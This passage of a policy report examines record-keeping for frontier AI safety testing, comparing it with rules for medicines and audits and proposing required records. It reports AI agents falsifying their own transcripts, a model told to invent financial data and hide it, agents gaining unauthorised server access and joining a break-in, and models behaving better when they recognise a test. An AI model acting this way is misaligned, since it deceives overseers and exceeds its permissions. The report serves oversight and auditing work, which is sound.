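| Medicines (US) | Record of each batch; complete data from every test | During the work | Audit trail that keeps old entries, loosely enforced since 2003 | 1 year after the batch expires | FDA inspectors | The medicine counts as adulterated |
| Securities firms (US) | Trades, orders, balances, business messages | Trades daily; messages when sent | Unrewritable storage or an audit trail | Mostly 3 or 6 years | SEC, state and industry regulators | Fines, averaging about $24 million in the text-message cases |
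| Company audits (US) | Work done, evidence, conclusions, contrary information | 14 days after the report | No deletions; later additions dated and explained | 7 years | PCAOB | The audit may count as deficient |
| High-risk AI (EU, from December 2027) | Technical file with signed test reports; automatic logs | File has no closing date | No specific rule in the Act | File 10 years; logs 6 months | National authorities | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
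| General-purpose models (EU) | Documentation; for the riskiest models, a report with results and sample transcripts | Normally by release, then in dated versions | AI Office holds the reports, but not the records beneath them | 10 years for documentation; none stated for transcripts | AI Office | Same as for high-risk AI |
| Frontier AI (US states) | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risks | On publication or submission | Only a ban on false statements | 5 years, for redacted material | Officials receive summaries; Illinois auditors can see more | None listed for failing to keep records |

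The EU's ten-year retention period for AI is longer than the periods for audit papers and medicines, but it applies mostly to documentation and descriptions, whereas the period for medicines covers every test result. A reviewer would learn more from complete transcripts kept for four years than from a summary kept for ten.

Under the older rules, a missing record can itself be a breach, but a state Attorney General may have to prove that an AI developer's statement was false without the record needed to show it.

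Published comparisons mostly recommend borrowing from the older rules. *AI System Documentation*, from NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, calls the retention rules of the SEC and the tax authority "useful referents". NTIA's *Financial Assurance* collects suggestions from public comments, including a board like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. That model is politically vulnerable, since the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likens the EU's documentation duties for AI to those of the nuclear industry, though the nuclear duties did not prevent the record irregularities at Le Creusot.

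### Four kinds of failure

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the logs that AI agents' software keeps, sorts faulty records into omissions, rewrites and fabrications. The cases in medicines, audits, nuclear power and AI include a fourth kind, records that nobody made.

At Hamaoka, staff never wrote down why they chose each simulated earthquake wave, and interviews after a tip-off filled some of the gap. At OpenAI, a misconfigured service dropped customers' audit-log events for about three months, and the company learned of the failure from customers. A list of required records, fixed in advance, would have caught both problems if it had included the reason for each choice and the number of events each service should send. People also fail to keep records when they don't realise that a rule might apply. In a hypothetical case from Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses*,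 a broker-dealer's compliance officer drafts a procedure with ChatGPT and saves neither the prompts nor the replies, and the regulator then alleges a record-keeping failure.

The most common problem in these cases is omitted records. The Le Creusot forge gave customers files that left out problems noted in its internal versions, Chubu showed its regulator only the waves it had selected, and some medicine laboratories discarded failing results. OpenAI's early selection of transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity, apparently without intent to mislead. These omissions came to light through the forge's archive, a contractor's reports, FDA inspections and the agents' message board, respectively.

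Staff can address omissions by completing a list before they know the results. *Evaluation Cards* has testers publicly register their methods, decision criteria and permitted deviations before a run. An outsider can also compare the file with a record that staff can't easily edit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a company's failure to account for all its computing use could be a sign that it is misleading its auditors. In the invented example, the developer kept 1,500 of 4,500 attempts, so its computing bill would be roughly three times what the surviving files account for.

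Arthur Andersen, Chubu and DigiNotar all had records altered or deleted. Inspectors found Chubu's overwritten data, and Fox-IT's investigators found that the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs. Hashes lodged with an outsider beforehand would have exposed changes to any record they covered. But a hash can't restore a shredded memo, so an investigator who needs the contents also needs a copy that the people under investigation can't reach.

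Some records were false from the start. South Korean suppliers forged certificates, KPMG staff invented minutes, and OpenAI's agents put false entries in their own transcripts. A tip-off exposed the worst of the Korean cases, KPMG found and reported its own staff, and the agents' recorded reasoning revealed their false entries. Getting certificates directly from the laboratory would have stopped the Korean forgeries, and trusted timestamps would have exposed the KPMG minutes. A log that the agents couldn't access would have helped with the transcripts.

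*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a set of studies that an AI agent ran and wrote up under a person's direction, reports a similar failure in its own work. One document described an analysis as registered in advance, but the agent had computed the result and saved it to the project's repository a day before the registration. The author withdrew the document and disclosed the error. An outside timestamp would have shown the order of events without relying on the author's honesty.

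The three main controls cover different failures:

| Failure | Audit trail or hash | List fixed in advance | Second, independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never made | No | Yes, if the list includes it | Shows that the event happened, but rarely why |
| Left out | Only if it reached the log first | Yes | Yes |
| Altered | Yes, if outsiders hold the hashes or the trail is out of reach | Shows deletions, but not edits | Yes, for what it covers |
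| False from the start | Only if the date is false | No | Yes |

### One writer or two

Dai and colleagues tested the difference between a sealed log and a second record. They added a hash chain to the log of a program that runs a coding agent, then made the program record 28 runs falsely. In half of the runs, it left out the model's reply, and in the other half, it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check.

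When researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs, groups of three people who read the logs carefully and decided by majority noticed 37% of the changes, and the best AI reader noticed about half. The researchers then compared logs with a separate ledger of the messages between the program and the model. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used program, sometimes rejected a model's reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

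The ledger worked as well as it did partly because the researchers started every run inside it. A developer that wanted to hide a test could run it outside the ledger.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a company claims that its agent sends documents outside the firm only with a person's approval. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, all with valid signatures and hashes, but the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that a check confined to the audited party's own records can't confirm that every action followed the policy, because the party could have left out a violation. One properly documented violation would refute the claim.

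The same asymmetry applies to the hypothetical developer's claim that its model scores below 20%. A valid 31% result refutes the claim, but 1,500 genuine transcripts averaging 12% can't confirm it. Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. OpenAI's agents did invent entries, so reviewers should also check damaging entries against another source.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log that protects the events it receives. The paper lists completeness as a non-goal, so the system doesn't guarantee that the log receives every event.

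Crash investigators have long compared the cockpit voice recorder with the flight data recorder to separate what the crew said from what they did (*The Compliance Gap*, 2026). A second record is much weaker if whoever made the first one also handles it, as happened with the South Korean warranties.

### What does not carry over to AI

A medicine inspector can usually assume that a test measures what it should, because the rules in eCFR require a manufacturer to establish and document the accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and reproducibility of its test methods. The manufacturer's quality unit must also approve any change to those methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes AI evaluation methods as still maturing, so a developer could keep complete records of a test that measures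 the wrong thing.

Keeping AI tests as stable as the medicine rules require would do harm, because developers need to replace tests that have become too easy for models. The medicine rules also require staff to record and justify every deviation from the written procedure, which would work well for AI. Staff could change a test halfway through, as long as they recorded the old version, the new one and the reason.

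A tested medicine also stays much the same after release, whereas an AI product can change within a week. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model shouldn't carry over to an updated one. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a new tool or a looser filter can change the risk even if the model stays the same. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a cryptographic check that the released version is the one staff evaluated. A check that covers only the model file won't detect changes to the tools or filters.

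AI regulators also have far fewer people to read the records. Spectroscopy counted 878 FDA citations for breaches of the laboratory-records section alone over seven fiscal years, between 104 and 145 a year. Independent AI evaluation has no comparable workforce yet. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, will have a state agency designate organisations qualified to verify AI systems, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. At OpenAI, the three investigators had nearly 100 working years of reading to do. If regulators demand more records without more staff, they will have to rely on random samples and on AI readers that make mistakes.

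More inspectors wouldn't be enough, as Le Creusot showed. Inspectors also need the authority to choose samples and obtain records from third parties.

Medicine manufacturers must also keep a reserve sample from each batch until a year after the batch expires, usually at least twice the amount needed for all the required tests. If the records look doubtful, a laboratory can test the medicine itself. The AI equivalent is a stored copy of the model, which has the advantage that testing doesn't use it up. A reviewer could repeat the invented developer's 4,500 attempts as often as the budget allowed. But neither the EU's Code nor the state laws require developers to keep old models, and a repeat would also need the original tools, prompts and test environment.

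Developers may withdraw an AI model within a year or two, but its records can matter for much longer. Manufacturers can discard the records for a batch of medicine soon after the batch expires, because patients should no longer be taking it. An AI developer, however, may rely on an old model to justify releasing a new one. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 5, for example, depends partly on a single protein-design run by Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic deleted Mythos 5 and the transcript of that run, a reviewer could no longer check the comparison between the two models, even with every record of Opus 5 intact.

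## The records a frontier AI rule would need to require

No AI law in force requires a frontier developer to keep everything a reviewer would need to check a safety test. A rule that did could be fairly short. It would list eleven kinds of record, and software could write most of them automatically:

| Record | What a reviewer can't do without it | Nearest existing AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Run register | Notice that a run is missing | None |
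| Model version and settings for each run | Interpret or repeat a score | EU Code, as a description in the risk report |
| All transcripts, with a reason for discarding any run | Check the scores, or judge whether staff were right to discard a result | EU Code, for samples only |
| Scoring code and human grades | Tell a model's failure from a grader's mistake | EU Code, as a description of the method |
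| Steps from raw data to published figure | Recalculate the figure | None |
| Incidents and monitoring alerts | Learn how often something went wrong, and whether staff missed a warning | EU Code, for serious incidents; state laws, for short reports |
| Changes to risk thresholds | See whether the limit moved after the result came in | State laws, for published safety frameworks |
| Decision to proceed, and the evidence before it | Find out what the decision-makers knew | EU Code, as an account with no stated retention period |
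| Lineage of training checkpoints | Connect the tested model with the released one | None |
| Log of access and deletion | Find out who removed a record, and when | None |
| Reviewer's own file | Check the reviewer | Illinois, from 2028, for the audit report only |

The table leaves out the EU AI Act's duty to file test logs because that duty covers high-risk systems such as hiring tools, not the models themselves.

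### Test runs and scores

A reviewer can compare the count in the run register with the other records. Before each run starts, staff would enter the test, the setup, the planned number of attempts and the person responsible. Testing software could block any run that has no entry.

A workable rule would require records of every run of any test that the developer's safety framework or a published safety claim relies on, whatever the run's purpose. Exempting exploratory runs would let staff relabel an unwelcome result as exploratory. Requiring a form for every experiment would be unreasonable, since researchers experiment constantly.

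*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by the non-profit AVERI, recommends that testers register their plans in advance. But a developer could register an honest plan, carry it out ten times and report only the best attempt. A reviewer would need a count of runs to know that the other attempts took place.

The settings for each run should include the prompt, the tools, the time and token limits, and whether safeguards were on. The transcripts should include the model's reasoning where the developer captures it, because investigators used that reasoning to find the false entries that OpenAI's agents had made.

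The rule would need to cover scoring code because nobody can check a score without knowing how the developer calculated it. OpenAI has published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, to help the industry agree on a common measure of progress. The figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. The way software splits text into tokens can change the figure even if two models predict the text equally well. Being able to check these figures matters more now that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, along with other evaluations, to set limits on model capabilities.

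If people grade the answers, the developer should keep each grader's marks. Two graders who give a virology answer 0.4 and 1.0 produce the same average as two who both give it 0.7, but the first two disagree about how good the answer was. If a model does the grading, the developer should keep its version, instructions and replies.

The best record of how raw data became a published figure is a program that reads the transcripts and their grades and prints the figure. A reviewer can run it to check the figure and read the code to see which attempts the program leaves out.

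### Warnings, limits and decisions

A developer's list of incidents depends on what it counts as an incident. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

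OpenAI has since widened its criteria for reporting cases. On 16 September it published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour under a new framework. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that a case no longer has to cause harm to qualify. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said the reports didn't show how often such behaviour occurred, and the company still chooses which cases to publish.

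If a developer kept a full list of monitoring alerts, recording who examined each one, what they decided and why, a reviewer could estimate how often the alerts pointed to real problems. Suppose monitors raise 400 alerts in a month and staff close 394 as harmless. The low number of remaining cases is reassuring only if those 394 decisions were sound, so the record has to include the dismissed alerts.

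Thresholds change too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on AI capabilities that could move as confidence in safety techniques grows. That seems sensible, but reviewers would need to know when each limit changed. In the invented example from the first section, raising the limit from 20% to 35% would make the 31% result acceptable. Raising it before the tests would be a policy choice, but a reviewer would want to know why if staff raised it the day after that result. The record should include the old and new limits, the reason for the change, who approved it, and which results they had already seen. The state laws require developers to publish and justify a material change to their framework, but not to disclose which results they had when they made it.

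A developer decides whether to proceed with a model at several points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research in isolated environments to use by the company's own employees, and another before wider release. The EU's Code requires a report only for release, so the earlier move from research to everyday internal use could leave much less of a record.

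OpenAI adds that an internal advisory group "may" review these judgements. The record should therefore name the people who did review a decision, list the documents they had, and include any disagreement. If the invented developer's decision paper mentioned only the 12% result, a reviewer would need to find out whether staff withheld the 31% result from managers or managers knew about it and left it out of the paper.

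### Models, deletions and the reviewer's file

A developer usually has several versions of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists training snapshots, internal research models, preview versions for partners and versions adapted for one customer, and warns that an audit may look only at the best-behaved one. A lineage record gives each version's date and hash, the version it was built from and the changes made. If staff tested snapshot 7 and released a model built from snapshot 9, a reviewer can use the record to see what changed between them and judge whether the test result still applies.

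The paper also proposes an outside check, in which auditors compile a statistical signature of a model's behaviour and compare it with the deployed version. This would catch an incorrect lineage record even if it looked orderly.

The log of access and deletion has to cover administrators, who could otherwise erase evidence of their own actions. It also has to cover AI agents, some of which gained administrator access to an OpenAI server in July. Neither group should be able to edit the log. Staff could still delete records for good reason, but the log would keep an entry for each deletion.

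*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. The file should also include the company's objections, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. Illinois allows developers to restrict what auditors copy and take away, so a rule needs to state that the auditor may keep a file.

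### Timing, custody and retention

The rule also needs to specify when each record becomes final. Staff would complete the register entry before a run, software would record the settings at the start, and each transcript would become final when the attempt ended. Staff would record the reason for discarding a run on the day they discarded it. The decision file would become final when the decision-maker signed it, and as with audit papers, any later addition to it would need a date, a name and a reason.

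The developer would send hashes of the records to an independent log every day. For tests that decide whether a model is released, an outside custodian should also hold a sealed copy of the transcripts. This copy gives thieves a second target, but the custodian couldn't read it if the developer kept the decryption key and a regulator held a spare.

How long a developer must keep a record should depend on how long people rely on it. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act came close by requiring retention for the life of the model plus five years. But a developer may cite an old model's results to justify a new one, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. Suppose model A is in use until January 2029, and the safety argument for model B relies on A's tests. If B stays in use until January 2031, the developer should keep the records of A's tests until January 2036,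 two years longer than A's own dates would require. Use inside the company should also count. The extension should apply only to results that the later argument cites, because otherwise a developer with a chain of models would have to keep everything forever.

Routine deletion should stop as soon as staff have reason to suspect a serious incident. At OpenAI, a freeze on deletion that started with the 27 June alert would have protected the agents' message board more than three weeks before the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

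A freeze can interfere with repairs, since engineers may need to wipe a compromised server quickly. The rule could let them wipe it once they have copied its contents. Regulators should also be able to order a freeze, and the developer should need their permission to end it.

### Where the missing setups would surface

The invented developer kept only the 1,500 plain-prompt transcripts out of 4,500. With the listed records in place, the gap would show up in several places:

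| Record | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| Run register | Three entries of 1,500 attempts each, with transcripts for only one |
| Settings | The two runs without transcripts had tools, and one had prompts that staff spent weeks refining |
| Log of deletions | The name of the person who deleted 3,000 transcripts, and the date |
| Program behind the published figure | It reads only the plain-prompt folder |
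| Decision file | It mentions 12% and no other result |

A reviewer can detect missing transcripts by sampling the register instead of counting the files. If only a third of the registered attempts have transcripts and the reviewer picks five attempts at random, the chance that all five transcripts exist is about 0.4% (one third to the fifth power).

Suppose the developer did keep the tuned transcripts, and staff say they set the 31% aside because the model had found the answer key. If the records give a separate reason for each discarded attempt, the reviewer can check how much of the result the leak explains. The tuned setup solved 465 of 1,500 attempts. If the key appeared in 120 of the 465, removing them leaves 345 successes in 1,380 attempts, or 25%, which is still over the 20% limit. The leak would have to account for at least 207 of the 465 to bring the rate under the limit. The reviewer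 could not do this calculation from a single note that "the model saw the answers."

A determined developer could leave the 3,000 attempts out of the register. Computing records might reveal them, but only if the company tracks use by project, because at 100,000 tokens each the attempts would use 300 million tokens, too few to stand out in a frontier developer's total. Otherwise, the best chance of discovery is a report from the staff who ran them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels and even rewards for employees who report concealment.

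### The cost of storing it

All 4,500 transcripts would take up 1.8 GB, assuming 100,000 tokens an attempt and 4 bytes a token. Storing them for ten years would cost a little over four dollars at about two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage.

Even long transcripts would cost little to store. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation averaged three million tokens each, they would take up about 16 GB. Ten million training transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would take up 4 TB, which would cost about $80 a month to store.

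Copies of the test environment can be much larger. If the developer saved a 20 GB disk image for every attempt, 4,500 attempts would take up 90 TB and cost about $1,800 a month to store. Saving one image for each of the three setups would take only 60 GB, and the transcripts would record what each attempt changed. A copy of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 TB and cost only about $40 a month. Protecting that copy from theft would cost far more, but the developer already protects the models it sells.

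### Objections

In *New York's RAISE Act*, the lawyer John Eden argues that test records could amount to "compliance theater", with developers carefully filing tests that predict very little. He expects disasters on the scale the Act addressed, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, to come from complex interactions between a system and the real world, which a controlled test can't reproduce. Eden was describing the Act before legislators removed the duty to keep test results.

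Good records can't improve a bad test. But some dangerous behaviour does appear in testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a hacking evaluation. Complete transcripts also let researchers check after an accident whether earlier tests contained warnings, and use what they learn to improve the tests. Record-keeping would do less good if nobody read the files, since a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model. No AI rule of this kind has been in force, so there is no direct evidence that one would reduce harm.

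Developers also have reason to worry that records could expose trade secrets and dangerous content. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that at least two frontier companies have already lost research secrets to theft, and transcripts of a model designing a virus would be useful to people who want to cause harm. The paper suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts. Such precautions are common in company takeovers, where buyers examine a rival's secrets. Newer methods that let both sides protect their secrets during a test have worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems. The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the records, but a poor reason not to keep them.

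Retention rules are harder to write for personal data. Evaluation transcripts contain little about real people because evaluations mostly use invented tasks, but alerts from a product in use may include private conversations. The rule could require developers to keep the alert, the decision and the reason for the full retention period, and to delete the conversation after some months unless it is part of an incident. The conversation's hash can stay in the log if the developer added a random number to the file before hashing it and deletes that number along with the conversation. Staff names are also personal data, but the developer should keep them because reviewers need to know who approved a release.

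A duty to keep written doubts may lead staff to stop writing them down, as it may with auditors. Automatic records avoid most of this problem because software writes them regardless of what staff prefer. For decisions, the rule could require a short form with the result, the choice, the reason and a space for dissent, and make leaving the form blank a breach in itself.

Staff could still make the actual decision informally and fill in the form afterwards. The AVERI paper recommends interviewing people in several departments to compare how they make decisions with what company policy requires. That would help, although no rule can make people write candidly.

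Eden also argues that the RAISE Act could burden start-ups, but the start-up in his example would be exempt. It has $30 million in capital and spends $5 million on distillation, a way of training a smaller model from a larger one, while the Act, as he describes it, applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. If lawmakers later lower the threshold, they could require small developers to keep only the records that software generates automatically, plus a one-page note on each release.

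Outside audits cost much more than records do. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but about 3% of the start-up's entire capital.

### What auditors and developers propose

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, which Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported in January. The paper that AVERI led sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies:

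| Level | Length of audit | Evidence the auditor gets | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Access to the model, company statements, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, computing records, staff interviews | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
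| 3 | Several years | Detailed logs, full access to models, internal safety messages | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It predicts that second-level audits would catch developers that cherry-pick favourable results, partly because auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests. In the invented example, an auditor who repeated the plain-prompt test would get about 12% again. Sampling the testing logs wouldn't help if the developer had deleted the logs of its other runs. An auditor might discover the higher figure through independent elicitation, but a register would show on the first day that runs were missing. The second level would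 therefore work much better if a rule required a register first.

The AVERI paper leaves tamper-evident logging to the fourth level, which it says might be possible by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September the company recommended write-once storage for agents' transcripts, so that investigators could rely on them after an incident. OpenAI's recommendation could take effect earlier because protecting one set of transcripts is a small job that developers could do now, whereas the AVERI paper means logging across a company's entire infrastructure, with evidence from the hardware. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, and leave out the use of models inside or outside the company.

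Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", which they name after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. A developer might submit a safer version of its model for testing, which a lineage record would help expose. But a model might also recognise a test and behave better. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track how often models notice that they are in a test, and a reviewer would need that figure for each run.

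OpenAI and AVERI both want safety cases, but there is no agreement on how rigorous they can be. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about them "nascent" and set out to rethink their foundations. Either way, a reviewer without the records could check whether a safety case's argument is logical but not whether its evidence is true. There is also a gap in coverage, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

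Companies also disagree about who should set the standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A Chinese article by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, reports that the body would write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, and that some people fear it will shut out competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

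OpenAI also calls for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). In a separate proposal for international standards, the company suggests "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). A list of required records would be a good start on such a definition. But OpenAI says its international standards wouldn't automatically require regulators to review or approve a model before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

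Anthropic has gone furthest on access. ETV Bharat reports that the company has promised outside evaluators permanent access at the level of its own employees, which is more than most auditors in other industries get. Even with that access, an evaluator who arrives in 2027 can't read transcripts from 2026 unless someone kept them.

The proposals differ most on who bears the consequences when a record is missing. Altman and Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each capability limit, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* would have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Neither proposal covers records lost by accident, and always assuming the worst would punish an honest mistake as harshly as a cover-up. A rule could instead treat any registered run without transcripts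 as a failed safety test until the developer repeats it with the same settings. The invented developer would then have to rerun 3,000 attempts before release.
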